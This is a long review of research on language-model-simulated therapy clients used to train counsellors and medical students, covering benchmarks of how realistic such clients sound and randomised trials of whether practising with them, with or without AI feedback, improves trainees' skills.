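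The closest equivalent to a trainee in the research is a simple statistical program. Researchers trained it on simulated patients to predict from the other eight PHQ-9 answers whether a person had any suicidal thoughts, then tested it on thousands of real people. Among those who scored 15 to 19 on the eight questions, it predicted that 73% would have such thoughts, but 38.5% did. Among those who scored 5 to 9, it predicted 0.4%, but 6.3% did. The second error is more dangerous because a counsellor who had learned the same pattern might not ask a mildly depressed client about suicide, and roughly one in 16 of those clients would have suicidal thoughts.

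Unlike that program, trainees learn from lectures and supervisors, and a good course teaches them to ask everyone about suicide. The program improved greatly once the researchers adjusted its predictions using data from 1,000 real people, which suggests that some contact with real clients might correct a trainee's expectations too.

The harm from uniform symptoms may be small, however. A trainee might meet only five or six simulated clients, and a teacher can choose ones that differ. Much of what beginners practise, such as reflections and open questions, doesn't depend on the client's symptoms. Clients also differ in their histories, families and manner of speaking, none of which the PHQ-9 measures. Uniform symptoms are probably a bigger problem for trainees learning to assess patients than for those practising listening skills.

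### Models that nobody has tested

The 17 models in *The Average Patient* include GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. None belongs to the current leading families (GPT-6, Gemini 4, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5). Keough's four are cheap models that were available at the end of 2025.

The newer models may well be better at severity, given how much reasoning helped there, but they are not necessarily more varied. On the PHQ-9, GPT-5.2's answers were about a third as varied as those of the much older GPT-4o, and none of the 52 combinations of model and settings exceeded 57% of the human level of variation. Developers can test newer models themselves, because the survey answers are public and a few hundred completed questionnaires are enough for the comparison.

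## Simulated conversations compared with human ones

Questionnaires can measure a simulated client's symptoms but not how it talks. If Gareth had a real person's symptoms but described them in three tidy paragraphs and then thanked the counsellor for helping him see things differently, a trainee would get no practice in drawing him out. Several studies have compared what simulated clients say with what people say. Most found that simulated clients move past their problems too quickly. Their findings differ on whether such clients say too much or too little, because the studies used different people for comparison.

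### What PSI-Bench measures

*PSI-Bench*, released in April 2026, is a set of automatic tests for simulated patients with depression. The researchers took the profiles of people in recorded conversations and had a language model play each person in a new conversation, with another language model as the counsellor. They then compared the new transcripts with the original ones.

For single turns, the tests count the words in each message and sentence. For whole dialogues, they measure how varied the patient's vocabulary is and how often the patient uses words that psychologists associate with depression: absolute terms such as "always", gloomy words such as "lonely", and hesitations such as "um". For the whole group of patients, the tests track the first 16 turns, and a language model labels every message by tone (positive, negative or neutral) and by the patient's progress. A message is labelled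 "problem" if the patient is distressed or stuck, "transition" if they are starting to reflect, "change" if they have reached a new understanding or a plan, and "filler" if it is small talk.

The researchers turn each result into a score from 0 to 100 for similarity to the human conversations. For length, the formula is:

s = 100 × exp(−|log(c_sim / c_human)|)

Here c_sim and c_human are the average word counts. The formula divides the smaller count by the larger one and multiplies by 100. People averaged 18.24 words per message, and Patient-Ψ running on the Qwen2.5-72B model averaged 63.91, so it scores 100 × 18.24 / 63.91 = 28.5. A simulated patient that averaged 5.2 words would get the same score because it would be too brief by the same factor. Sentence length is scored separately, at 52.0 in this case (9.16 words against 17.63), and the length score is the average of the two, about 40.

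Of the 1,398 human conversations, 923 are online chats in which one crowdworker seeks support from another. The other 475 are transcripts from AnnoMI and HOPE, two similar collections of counselling videos. The researchers tested Patient-Ψ and Roleplay-doh with the same seven models, making 14 systems. The models were GPT-4.1 mini, two open models from OpenAI, two versions of Llama and two of Qwen, all much less capable than today's best.

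### Longer, tidier and sooner cheerful

In this table, vocabulary variety is the average number of words a patient says before repetition lowers the share of different words to 72%.

| | People | Simulated patients, lowest to highest system |
|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 18 | 64–319 |
| Words per sentence | 9 | 15–28 |
| Vocabulary variety, average | 66 | 58–118 |
| Vocabulary variety, standard deviation between patients | 24 | 7–10 |
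| Depression-related words per 1,000 | 24 | 6–22 |
| Messages with at least one such word (%) | 34 | 50–93 |

The simulated patients also recovered too fast. Over 40% of the people were still at the "problem" stage throughout the 16 turns, but the simulated patients were moving out of it by about the third. Their messages were mostly negative at first and were turning positive by the fourth. At each turn, 30% to 50% of the people were neutral, whereas the simulated patients produced almost no neutral or filler messages after the first turn. A trainee who practised on them would rarely have to respond to noncommittal replies such as "yeah, I suppose".

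Some of this optimism may come from the counsellor, because the simulated patients talked to a model while the people had talked to other people. In one published example, the model's second message prompts the patient to picture "a small step toward feeling more grounded". A patient could reply hopefully to that just to be polite. The researchers got similar results with a second counsellor model, but it was also a language model trained to counsel, so the test doesn't rule out this explanation.

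The last row of the table is weak evidence for the researchers' suggestion that simulated patients repeatedly signal their depression, because longer messages are more likely to contain any given kind of word. If the words counted in that row occurred at random, at the rate people used them, about 35% of 18-word messages would contain one, which is almost exactly the observed figure. For Patient-Ψ on Llama 3.1 8B, whose messages average 142 words, the same calculation predicts 91%, and the observed figure was 92%. Length may also explain part of the narrow spread in vocabulary, because a measurement based on a few hundred words varies more by chance than one based on several thousand.

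Overall scores ranged from 33 for Roleplay-doh on the larger OpenAI open model to 62 for Patient-Ψ on Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest models tested. Switching between the two simulator designs on the same model changed the score by 8 points on average and 13 at most, while switching models changed it by up to 15 points within Patient-Ψ and 22 within Roleplay-doh. These scores don't really support the researchers' conclusion that the simulator's design matters more than the language model. A safer conclusion is that larger models don't reliably simulate patients better.

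### What 20 professionals thought

The researchers recruited 20 mental-health professionals online, mostly psychologists and social workers. The professionals labelled messages for mood and progress, and their majority labels matched the model's 85% of the time for mood and 80% for progress. They also compared pairs of simulated conversations and chose the one that better reflected how a real patient would communicate. The majority preferred the higher-ranked system in 92% of pairs, although the professionals agreed with each other only moderately.

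The professionals' choices are good support for the ranking, within limits. The two systems in each pair were at least four places apart, so the professionals did not have to choose between closely ranked systems. They saw only the first three patient messages, too few to confirm the findings about progress over 16 turns. They also had the original human conversation as a guide to style, so they were partly judging how closely each patient resembled it. Some choices had little to do with style. In one pair, a professional rejected a patient who had turned into an office worker unrelated to the profile, and none of the five measures directly tests whether a patient adheres to the profile.

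Their comments are more useful to a developer than the percentages. The less convincing patients told a coherent story in sophisticated language, understood themselves too well and suggested their own coping strategies. The convincing ones spoke briefly, hesitated and corrected themselves.

### Copying one person's way of talking

Developers may be able to remove much of this polish. *Words Caught in the Heart* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Pandora, a simulated client that plans what to say separately from how to say it. The plan for how to say it sets the length of the reply, how much the client hedges and how openly they name their feelings. It also draws on habits in the original client's lines, such as often saying "maybe".

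Four raters read remarks from 45 conversations and judged whether each sounded like AI. They judged that Pandora's remarks did 7% of the time, compared with 43% to 67% for five earlier designs, including versions of Patient-Ψ and Yang and colleagues' system. Without the plan for wording, this rose to 36% for Pandora. Pandora also scored 0.88 out of 1 for revealing background facts before the deeper ones that depend on them, while no earlier design scored above 0.42.

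The raters were co-authors, and the researchers can't rule out that some of them looked up which system had produced a remark. Single remarks also can't show whether a client changes too fast. Pandora's 7% doesn't mean that it talks almost like a person, because some of the original conversations, which scored 4%, are reconstructed or machine-generated.

### Students counselling a classmate or a model

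In *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* (2025), Rudolph, Steigerwald and Albrecht compared 64 text chats in which one student counselled another with 74 in which a student counselled a simulated client. Both sets used the same case studies. A program trained on a German category scheme for online counselling classified every sentence. The table shows the main results as percentages of the client's or counsellor's sentences.

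| Speaker | Type of sentence | Classmate as client | Model as client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Explaining the problem | 59.1 | 45.5 |
| Client | Solving the problem | 10.7 | 17.6 |
| Client | Closing the conversation | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| Counsellor | Reflecting and clarifying facts | 26.1 | 36.4 |
| Counsellor | Managing the conversation | 23.2 | 12.2 |
| Counsellor | Helping to solve the problem | 17.6 | 18.6 |

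The simulated clients clearly talked differently from the human ones. They disclosed their problem early, spent less time on it and turned to solutions, especially in the second half. This matches the *PSI-Bench* findings, but here a model counsellor can't be the cause. The counsellors devoted about the same share of their sentences to problem-solving in both settings, so they don't seem to have pushed the simulated clients towards solutions.

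The counsellors' behaviour also differed, but the cause is uncertain. Managing the conversation includes saying that the chat lasts 60 minutes or asking the client to take turns writing, and a program that waits for each message needs fewer such reminders. The two sets of chats also ran on different platforms, and some of the students who talked to the model came from another university. The figures in the table are shares of a total, so if one falls, others must rise. If sentences about managing the conversation are excluded, clarifying facts makes up 34% of the rest with classmates and 41% with the model, a smaller gap than in the table.

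A more important difference for training is that students asked classmates more detailed follow-up questions about what the client had already tried.

Rudolph and colleagues used a compressed version of Mixtral 8x7B, a small open model from 2023. The model is now old, so the study's percentages may not apply to current ones. Counting both speakers, messages averaged 29 words in chats with the model and 25 in chats between classmates, so even a weak model need not produce very long replies.

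### A model in every role

*MyMentorLLM* (Rizzi, Grecucci and Stella, 2026), released in July 2026, simulated 2,100 first sessions of CBT without human participants. Language models played the patient, a trainee therapist and a supervisor. The patients had depression, generalised anxiety or borderline personality disorder, and the researchers based them on three published clinical cases. After 31 turns, the trainee gave a diagnosis, the supervisor scored the session and commented on it, and the trainee could then change the diagnosis.

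The patients' emotional language fitted their disorders. A program counted words linked to eight emotions and compared the counts with those expected by chance. In all seven combinations of model and medium (text or speech), the depressed patients expressed sadness, and the borderline patients expressed both fear and sadness. The anxious patients expressed anticipation in all seven and fear in five. The trainees echoed these emotions more mildly.

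HOPE's human transcripts were a weak basis for comparison because they are in English and not sorted by diagnosis, while the simulated sessions were in Italian. The researchers therefore used the transcripts only for a general impression of how emotions pass between therapist and patient. They compared the simulated patients' emotions with textbook descriptions of each disorder, which a stereotyped patient would easily match.

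The researchers compared the simulated trainees with published scores from 1,264 real CBT sessions by 413 clinicians, who averaged 31 out of 66. They instructed the simulated trainees to perform at this level, but in six of the seven combinations the trainees averaged between 41 and 56. The exception, at 30, was a pair of Gemini models that talked to each other aloud. Their lower score may be due to the supervisor rather than the speech. A different model supervised those sessions, whereas in every other combination one model played all three roles and so scored its own work. Adding speech to two other models lowered their scores by only about three points. No human supervisor rated the sessions, so the high scores could mean that the simulated trainees were too skilled or that the simulated supervisors were too generous.

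The supervisors' feedback raised correct diagnoses of borderline personality disorder from 65% to 83% but lowered those of depression from 91% to 83%. Trainees played by the smallest model abandoned 12% to 16% of their correct diagnoses after hearing from the supervisor. Human students might trust their own judgement more, or they might defer in the same way, but the study included no human supervisors or students for comparison.

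### Which people make a fair comparison?

Recordings of ordinary therapy seem the obvious standard for comparison, but researchers who obtain them often can't share them because they contain private information. *How Real Are Synthetic Therapy Conversations?* (BN, Mattioli and colleagues, 2025) compared 200 such recordings, which the researchers couldn't release, with 200 sessions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The real patients were having prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress in which they retell the trauma at length. Speakers averaged 69 words per turn in the real sessions and 23 in the synthetic ones.

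By this standard the simulated sessions were too terse, while *PSI-Bench* found simulated patients much too wordy. Both findings can be right, because people may talk for minutes when describing an assault aloud but send only one line when typing to a stranger. Gareth is a text-based client in a first session, so support chats are a reasonable guide to how long his messages should be, even though crowdworkers are a poor guide to depression.

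Classmates are a doubtful standard for other reasons. *Using conversation analysis to inform role play and simulated interaction* (Pilnick, Trusson and colleagues, 2018) reviews studies in which students complained of artificial scenarios and poor acting. Trained role-players can be unrealistic too. In one study, medical students found real patients more willing than simulated ones to give information without constant prompting. If the same is true in counselling, a model that discloses more readily than a classmate could be closer to some real clients, though a simulated client who has solved his own problem by the fourth message would still be unrealistic.

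Counsellors may also behave differently with role-players than with real clients. Bard, Forsberg and colleagues (2023), in *Clinician motivational interviewing skills in 'simulated' and 'real-life' consultations differ*, recorded 36 Swedish cattle vets advising actors by telephone and their own clients on farms. The vets showed less empathy and partnership with the real farmers and did less to draw out their reasons for change, though the vets who were most skilled with actors tended to be the most skilled with farmers. The study did not involve counsellors, and its real consultations were in person rather than by telephone, but it suggests a limit to studies like Rudolph and colleagues'. Even if students treated a simulated client exactly as they treat a classmate, they might treat a real client differently.

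Public videos partly avoid the privacy problem. In *Feel the Difference?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 76 CBT sessions from sites such as YouTube and compared 58 of them with generated sessions from CACTUS. They tracked how positive or negative each client's words were during the session. The average correlation between two generated clients was 0.22, compared with 0.02 between two real ones. Both figures are low, but the generated clients' moods followed a more similar course, as *PSI-Bench* also found. People who allow a session to appear online may not be typical, and some of the videos may be demonstrations.

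Larger archives exist, but they can contain few clients. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) draws on 1,573 transcribed sessions with only 37 clients. That is too few clients to show how much clients differ, but the sessions provide enough data to study how they react from one turn to the next. The researchers scored the transcripts with a language model and found that clients disclosed slightly more when therapists showed more empathy and explored more. Rapport in the previous session made no detectable difference. These small effects suggest that a simulated client who confides everything after one kind remark is reacting too strongly. A developer could use such data to decide how much one good question should change what a simulated client such as Gareth is willing to say.

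## Randomised studies with trainees

How realistic a simulated client seems does not show whether trainees learn from it, so researchers have to study the trainees. In a randomised trial, chance decides which kind of practice each trainee gets, so the groups should start out alike, and a later difference between them probably comes from the practice. Several such trials appeared in 2026, but they measured different things.

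If a trainee feels ready to see clients after an afternoon talking to Gareth, a simulated client, her confidence has risen. If she handles the conversation well, her performance is good. Learning is a lasting change in what she can do, and it shows only when she later talks to someone new without help. She could therefore become more confident without learning anything, or learn a lot from a difficult conversation she struggled through.

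### Practice with and without feedback

For *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2026) recruited 94 novice counsellors online in the United States and Britain. Most had studied psychology, social work, nursing or counselling, and all had less than a year's experience. The participants used CARE, a training website whose simulated clients come from the Roleplay-doh project.

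The session lasted 75 minutes. After a five-minute tutorial, every trainee typed to the same three clients in the same order. The first chat, a ten-minute test before practice, was with a 35-year-old man who was alone after the holidays and estranged from his parents. Trainees then practised for 20 minutes with a veteran whom a court had ordered into therapy and whose parents were looking after his children. The last chat, a ten-minute test after practice, was with Jane, a student with low mood who had grown up overshadowed by her athletic twin.

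Trainees were randomly assigned to talk to the veteran with or without feedback. In the feedback group, a second language model commented on each message after the trainee sent it, pointing out strengths and weaknesses, explaining what the message should have aimed for and suggesting another wording. Neither group got feedback during the chat with Jane.

Software then scored the test chats by measuring the share of each trainee's messages that showed strong empathy, a strong reflection or a strong question, and the share that contained a poor suggestion. Its labels agreed with those of human experts for 78% of messages on questions, 81% on empathy, 90% on reflections and 94% on poor suggestions. The figure for reflections overstates how well the software detects strong ones, because most messages contain none and a "no" label is usually correct. Its F1 score for reflections, which gives no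 credit for correct "no" labels, was 0.56 out of 1.

Another weakness is that the scoring software and the feedback model were trained on the same collection of expert comments on peer counselling, so trainees who got feedback were practising for something close to the test. This doesn't matter much if those experts judge empathy well, but nobody asked clients whether they felt better understood by these trainees.

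### What changed

Louie and colleagues report their results as effect sizes, written d. An effect size divides an average difference by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual trainees vary:

d = average difference / standard deviation

In the group that practised without feedback, the share of messages with strong empathy fell by 9.6 percentage points between the lonely man and Jane. The standard deviation of the trainees' individual changes was about 18.5 points, so d = −9.6 / 18.5 = −0.52, a medium effect by convention. If the changes follow a bell curve, about 70% of these trainees showed less empathy at the end than at the start.

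The table gives the changes in percentage points, with d in brackets. For poor suggestions, a fall is an improvement.

| Skill | Practice only | Practice with feedback | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 (−0.52) | +5.4 (0.23) | 15 (0.72) |
| Strong reflections | +1.4 (0.18) | +3.7 (0.32) | 2.3 (0.20) |
| Strong questions | +2.4 (0.12) | +6.6 (0.36) | 4.1 (0.22) |
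| Poor suggestions | −5.9 (−0.39) | −5.5 (−0.28) | 0.4 (0.02) |

Feedback had a clear effect on empathy (d = 0.72). A randomly chosen trainee from the feedback group would show a better change in empathy than one from the other group about 70% of the time.

The effect of feedback on reflections and questions is less clear. Both improved significantly with feedback and not without it, but the groups differed by only 2.3 and 4.1 points, which could easily be chance. Louie and colleagues note that the gains in these two skills resemble those from human supervision in another study, where d ranged from 0.29 to 0.49. This comparison favours CARE because the change from before to after also reflects anything else that changed, such as the client.

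Within the feedback group, trainees who saw more suggested wordings with strong empathy later showed more empathy themselves. Seeing good examples of reflections and questions was not linked to later use of those skills. This pattern is consistent with trainees copying the empathy in the examples, but the examples were not randomly assigned, because they depended on what each trainee had written.

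### Did the clients teach the trainees?

Louie and colleagues attribute the pattern to how the clients responded. They had instructed the clients to resist suggestions. If a trainee advised the lonely man to ring his parents, he doubted that it would help, and the trainee became less likely to give that sort of advice again. But they had not instructed the clients to react to empathy. A kind message got no better response than a brusque one, so trainees without feedback gradually stopped showing empathy.

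The explanation fits the table well. Both groups got the same signal about suggestions and reduced their poor ones by about the same amount. Empathy fell only in the group without feedback, which, unlike the feedback group, got no signal about it. If the explanation is right, practising with an unresponsive client can weaken a skill the trainee already had.

The personas fit it less well. Those of the lonely man and Jane include an instruction to be sceptical of suggestions. The veteran's has no such rule, although trainees spent the longest with him. His instructions are to ask the counsellor for guidance in difficult situations but to hesitate about coping techniques when he feels overwhelmed, so trainees get a mixed lesson from him about giving advice.

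The clients also may not have ignored empathy. A language model can soften when someone is kind even if its persona has no rule about kindness, and models usually soften too easily. Comparing the clients' replies after warm and cold messages would settle this and require only the transcripts.

Louie and colleagues offer a second explanation, that Jane was less forthcoming about her feelings. Her persona describes her as flat and not talkative, so trainees may have asked for information because she gave them little emotion to respond to. Every trainee met her last, so the trial can't separate a change in the trainees from a change of client. Rotating the order of the clients would have separated the two.

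Both groups met Jane, so she can't explain the gap between them, but how difficult she is affects how to interpret it. If any trainee would show ten points less empathy with Jane than with the lonely man, practice alone did no harm and feedback raised empathy by 15 points. If Jane is no harder than he is, practice alone lowered empathy by about ten points and feedback raised it by about five. The results fit both accounts, so Louie and colleagues are right to call practice alone only "potentially harmful" to empathy.

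A group that didn't practise would have helped to choose between these accounts. The researchers left it out because they wanted to know which parts of the training work, and because the test chats are also a form of practice. The trial also had no group whose clients responded to empathy. Louie and colleagues suggest that responsive clients may be enough to discourage a bad habit, but that trainees need feedback to adopt a good one. The trial can't support the claim that good habits require feedback, because none of its clients were instructed to reward them.

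A direct test would use two versions of Gareth. The first would mention his drinking only after the trainee had earned some trust, and the second would mention it at the tenth message whatever the trainee did. Trainees would practise with one version, with or without feedback, and a fifth group would not practise. If the explanation is right, trainees without feedback should keep their empathy with the first version and lose it with the second. CARE already has a suitable client, Katrina, who is instructed in her persona in *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* to open up about deeper struggles if the therapist shows empathy and patience.

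Even the clients' responses to suggestions may have been unrealistic. One trainee complained that the client seemed stuck in a loop of polite refusals, whereas most real people would call the third or fourth suggestion a good idea just to end the subject. If the trainee is right, the simulated clients made it much more obvious than real clients do that advice was bad.

### More confident, less empathetic

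The trainees also rated their confidence from 0 to 7 after each test chat. In the group without feedback, confidence in listening, reflecting and asking open questions rose by 0.36 points (d = 0.44), while empathy fell. In the feedback group, confidence in these skills rose by 0.13 points, but this rise and the difference between the groups could both be due to chance.

Louie and colleagues ranked the trainees on both confidence and performance. At the start, trainees in the practice-only group underestimated their performance by an average of 11.6 percentile points. By the end, they overestimated it by 5.7 points. A college that measured only trainees' confidence would have considered the exercise a success.

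The weakest trainees overrated themselves the most, especially in giving advice. This is partly a statistical effect, because when confidence and performance are only loosely related, people who rank lowest in one tend to rank higher in the other.

Trainees' comments on their last chat suggest that they learned a narrower lesson from the clients' resistance than the scores imply. In the practice-only group, 48% thought they had used suggestions well, compared with 14% of those who received feedback. Many still saw giving advice as the point of the job but now gathered more information first, and some kept rewording the same solution to win the client over. They made poor suggestions less often, but their idea of counselling changed little.

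The feedback also had drawbacks. One trainee who was criticised on six of seven messages felt that nothing would satisfy the AI and worried about becoming a "generic text counselor". Another, with experience of addiction, thought the emphasis on empathy was dangerous in the veteran's case because the children's safety should have come first.

*Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, a later study from the same project, tested feedback with 25 doctoral students over five weeks. After every practice session, the program randomly chose whether the student got AI feedback, and whether the student then reflected on single lines or on the whole session, so each student tried several conditions. Students rated the exercise 5.90 out of 7 for usefulness when they got feedback and compared their own lines with the AI's alternatives, and 4.61 when they got no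 feedback and reflected on the whole session.

In their next session, though, the students who had just done the top-rated exercise asked fewer strong questions, by about 13 percentage points. The researchers think these students may have been trying out other techniques. The drop may also be due to chance, because the researchers made a dozen such comparisons and the true drop could be as small as one point. A software fault had also hidden the reflection questions from many students in the comparison condition. Even with these doubts about the drop, the ratings are poor evidence that the exercise improved counselling.

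### Simulated patients against videos

In *The effect of AI-enabled virtual patient simulation on training outcomes and insecurities*, Cecil, Kokje and colleagues (2026) tested whether talking to a simulated patient is better than watching someone else talk to one. They randomly assigned master's students in clinical psychology and psychotherapy trainees in Germany and Britain to four sessions of one or the other. The simulated patients were animated figures on screen that answered aloud. They had depression, panic disorder, generalised anxiety or adjustment disorder, and the trainee had 15 to 20 minutes to reach a first diagnosis. After each session, a language model scored the trainee on five motivational interviewing techniques. The comparison group watched YouTube role-play videos about the same four disorders.

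The trainees rated their own competence, self-efficacy (how sure they were of their clinical skills) and insecurity before and after the four sessions, and answered 12 multiple-choice questions about the disorders. This table shows the average changes.

| Measure | Simulated patients | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Competence (1 to 6) | +0.15 | +0.14 |
| Self-efficacy (10-point scale) | +0.37 | +0.56 |
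| Insecurity (7-point scale) | −0.68 | −1.13 |
| Knowledge (% correct) | +0.4 | +3.7 |

None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant, and three of the four favoured the videos. This doesn't show that the two methods are equally good, because with 87 people in the analysis, the study could detect only differences of about d = 0.60 or larger and could have missed a useful advantage for either method. The gains also don't show that either method worked. No group went without training, and people who answer the same questionnaire again after a week of extra study may rate themselves higher anyway.

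Attrition weakens the result further. Of the 136 people who started, 46 (34%) dropped out, and the researchers excluded three more. Those who left resembled those who stayed in age, gender and other background details, but the two groups may have differed in how they got on with the training. A method looks better if the people it frustrates leave before the final questionnaire. Some said they left because the videos and questionnaires were in English.

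Trainees noticed the usual agreeableness in the simulated patients, which answered even vaguely worded questions. Cecil and colleagues suspect that this is why trainees reported no improvement in basic skills such as asking precise questions. This is plausible, but the video group had no agreeable patient and reported no improvement in those skills either.

Trainees who watched a video felt less insecure after one viewing, while those who practised with simulated patients felt less insecure only after two sessions. Cecil and colleagues attribute the delay to having to learn the program and hold a conversation at the same time. They also argue that beginners may learn more from watching a worked example than from trying the task. Watching may also make interviewing look easier than it is. A trainee who still feels insecure after a clumsy first attempt may be judging herself accurately, and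 only a test of skill could have shown which group had better reason to feel secure.

### Interviewing a person and a program

Yanagita (2026) reports a trial at Chiba University Hospital in Japan that did measure skill. Forty-eight fifth-year medical students each interviewed a patient with depression and a patient with appendicitis, once with GPT-4o playing the patient in a text chat and once with a physician playing the patient in person. This was a crossover trial, so every student used both formats, in random order and at least three days apart.

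Two specialists used parts of the Mini-CEX, a standard form for assessing how a doctor deals with a patient, to rate the interviews. The students averaged 23.9 with the human and 22.7 with the model. They did better with the human on history taking and overall competence. Their satisfaction and rapport were about the same with both, but they said they took the history more actively with the model (6.2 out of 7, compared with 5.8).

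The trial measured how well students interviewed each kind of patient, which is very little evidence of which kind they learned more from. The same students produced both scores, often within days of each other, so their lower scores in the typed interviews do not reflect a loss of skill. Typing is slow and prevents students from nodding, pausing or noticing a patient looking at the floor. A student can score lower in a harder or less familiar exercise and still learn more from it. To measure learning, the researchers would have had to train one group with the model and another with people, then test both groups with the same new patient.

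Dividing the difference of 1.24 points by the scores' standard deviation of 1.7 gives a d of about 0.73. This effect isn't comparable to the 0.72 for empathy in the CARE trial, because CARE compared how much two groups of trainees changed, while the Chiba study compared the same students in two settings.

Other evidence suggests that typing affects the results. *Utility of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Japanese Medical Interview Training*, an earlier crossover pilot, also found that qualified doctors scored lower when they typed to a model than when they met a human playing the patient. In *Simulated patient systems powered by large language model-based AI agents*, by contrast, 20 medical students interviewed both kinds of patient through the same text window without knowing which was which. The model matched or outperformed the humans on most measures, scoring 4.32 for keeping to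 the case script compared with their 4.08. However, many of those measures were the students' opinions, and the humans were trained volunteers without a medical background. The Chiba trial would have been a fairer comparison if the physician had also typed or the model had spoken.

### Testing trainees on somebody new

The best test of learning comes from cancer care. In *Effects of a Generative AI Virtual Patient on Serious Illness Communication Skills*, Haut, Hasan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 51 students and clinicians to spend half an hour either with SOPHIE, a simulated 60-year-old woman with incurable lung cancer, or reading about the same skills. When a trainee's message matches one of the program's patterns, the program selects an emotion and an outline for SOPHIE's reply, and a language model writes it. Trainees also got feedback after each of three exercises.

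Every trainee completed the trial, which included a video call with an actor playing a cancer patient before and after training. The actor rated the trainee without knowing which training they were assigned. Four other actors rated recordings of the calls without knowing the trainee's group or which call came first. On a scale from 0 to 1, the SOPHIE group improved by 0.09 more than the reading group overall and by 0.07 more on empathy.

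After practising with a program, these trainees did better with a person, which neither CARE nor the Chiba trial could have shown. But SOPHIE combines practice, feedback and a simulated client that reacts to what the trainee does, and the trial can't show which of these helped. The final test also came straight after the training, so the trial doesn't show whether the gain lasts.

Wang, Duggal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an AI-Powered Patient Simulator for Communication Skills Training*, looked for a longer-term effect in a British medical school. All 50 students took the usual communication course, and 22 of them also had a simulated patient to practise on for three months. The researchers compared scores in the school's own clinical examinations a year apart. The students with the simulator gained 4.4 points more than the others, relative to the pass mark. But the trial was much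 too small to show whether the simulator helped, and the true effect could be anything from a loss of 14 points to a gain of 22.

Wang and colleagues cite other trials with mixed results. In one, 56 students were split between GPT-simulated patients and ordinary role-play. The GPT group averaged 86.8 in a clinical examination, and the role-play group averaged 73.6. In another, with 378 students, practice with actors improved students' ratings of their own communication more than practice with an AI patient did.

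### Why the trials don't add up to one answer

| Trial | Simulated practice compared with | Training | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louie and colleagues | The same practice plus feedback | 20 minutes | Skills with a new simulated client, scored by software |
| Cecil and colleagues | Role-play videos | Four sessions of 15 to 20 minutes | Trainees' ratings of themselves |
| Yanagita | A physician playing the patient | Two cases with each kind of patient | Specialists' ratings of those same interviews |
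| Haut and colleagues | Reading | 30 minutes | Skills with an actor, rated by actors |
| Wang and colleagues | The usual course alone | Three months | Clinical examination |

The CARE trial offers little help to a teacher deciding whether to buy a simulator, because both of its groups used one. It is more useful to a teacher who already has a simulator and is considering adding feedback. Cecil and colleagues' comparison with videos is more relevant to the decision to buy, since videos are cheap and easy to find, but it relies on how trainees felt. The Chiba trial matters most for examinations, where its results are a reason not to compare a student who typed to a model with one who met a person.

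Twenty minutes with the veteran is too little to conclude that practice without feedback is useless, because a trainee might need several clients before noticing what works. It is also too little to show that the benefit of feedback would last a month. Louie and colleagues, Cecil and colleagues, and Haut and colleagues all took their final measurements soon after the training ended, and the Chiba trial had no later test.

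Louie and colleagues, Haut and colleagues and Wang and colleagues all tested trainees' skills in a new exercise after the practice. Wang and colleagues found no clear difference between their groups. In the other two trials, the group that did better had received feedback. Tanana and colleagues also found that feedback helped in their trial of ClientBot. The evidence for feedback is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular kind of simulated client, and none of these trials varied only how the client responds.

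### Nothing yet from real clients

None of these outcomes comes from a person who needed help. The closest are the ratings by Haut and colleagues' actors, who talked to the trainees directly. The studies described in *Effectiveness of AI-enhanced virtual patients for psychiatric interview training*, a 2026 meta-analysis, likewise measured learners' knowledge, confidence and skill at interviewing a simulated patient. A brief search of PubMed and a preprint archive found no trial that measured outcomes in the real clients of people who had trained this way, although one may exist.

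Such a trial could randomly assign trainees to simulated practice shortly before a placement, then ask their clients how well understood they felt, and record how many came back and whether their PHQ-9 scores fell. It would need far more trainees than any of the counselling trials above, because a trainee's strengths and faults affect all of that trainee's clients. Ten clients who see the same trainee therefore provide much less evidence about the training than ten who each see a different one.

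## Use in classrooms, clinics and crisis lines

A doctoral course in California, a German medical school and at least two American crisis services have already trained people with simulated clients, without waiting for trials with real clients. Their reports can rarely show whether trainees learned anything, because most had no comparison group and relied on questionnaires. But they do reveal problems that a short experiment with paid volunteers can miss, such as students who refuse to take part, patients who stop replying halfway through and trainees who get upset.

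### Sixteen weeks in a doctoral course

*Classroom Integration of AI-Simulated Patients and Automated Feedback in Doctoral Psychotherapy Training* (Converse, Louie and colleagues, 2026) followed 29 first-year clinical psychology students from September 2024 to March 2025. The study ran for six weeks of one course and ten weeks of the next, and used CARE, the training website that Louie and colleagues tested with novice counsellors.

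In the first course, the AI gave feedback but didn't play a client. Students took turns as therapist and patient in ten-minute role-plays, which they recorded and could upload for comments on eight skills, such as empathy and asking questions. In a survey, nine students rated their partners' feedback as more helpful than the AI's (3 against 2 on a scale from 0 to 4) and better at showing them what to improve (5.2 against 4.3 out of 6). The program worked from a transcript, so it missed tone, silence and gesture. Students liked the alternative wordings it suggested but complained that it kept telling them to empathise. Nine students out of 29 is a poor sample, especially since some of the others had stayed away because they didn't trust the tool.

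The second course introduced 12 simulated patients. Students spoke to them aloud, choosing from two to four each week, and then received AI feedback on each thing they said. The team adapted nine of the patients from scripts the course already used and three from documented cases of patients behaving sexually inappropriately towards clinicians. The scenarios also covered suicide risk, mandatory reporting and breakdowns of trust between patient and therapist. The alternative was Skillsetter, a commercial platform on which students watch a short video of an actor playing a patient, record one reply and get comments from an instructor or teaching assistant.

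The teaching team first made CARE compulsory, but some students objected, and in the second week the team let them do extra Skillsetter exercises instead. Students also found the AI's feedback too limited, so the teaching assistant began reviewing and commenting on three to five students' transcripts each week, which took one to two hours. That is not much time, but saving staff time is a large part of the appeal of simulated clients.

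Twenty-five students used the simulated patients and rated both methods from 1 to 7.

| What the method helped with | Simulated patients | Video clips |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from mistakes | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| Feeling immersed | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| Responding spontaneously | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Communicating beyond words | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Building an alliance with the patient | 4.5 | 3.8 |

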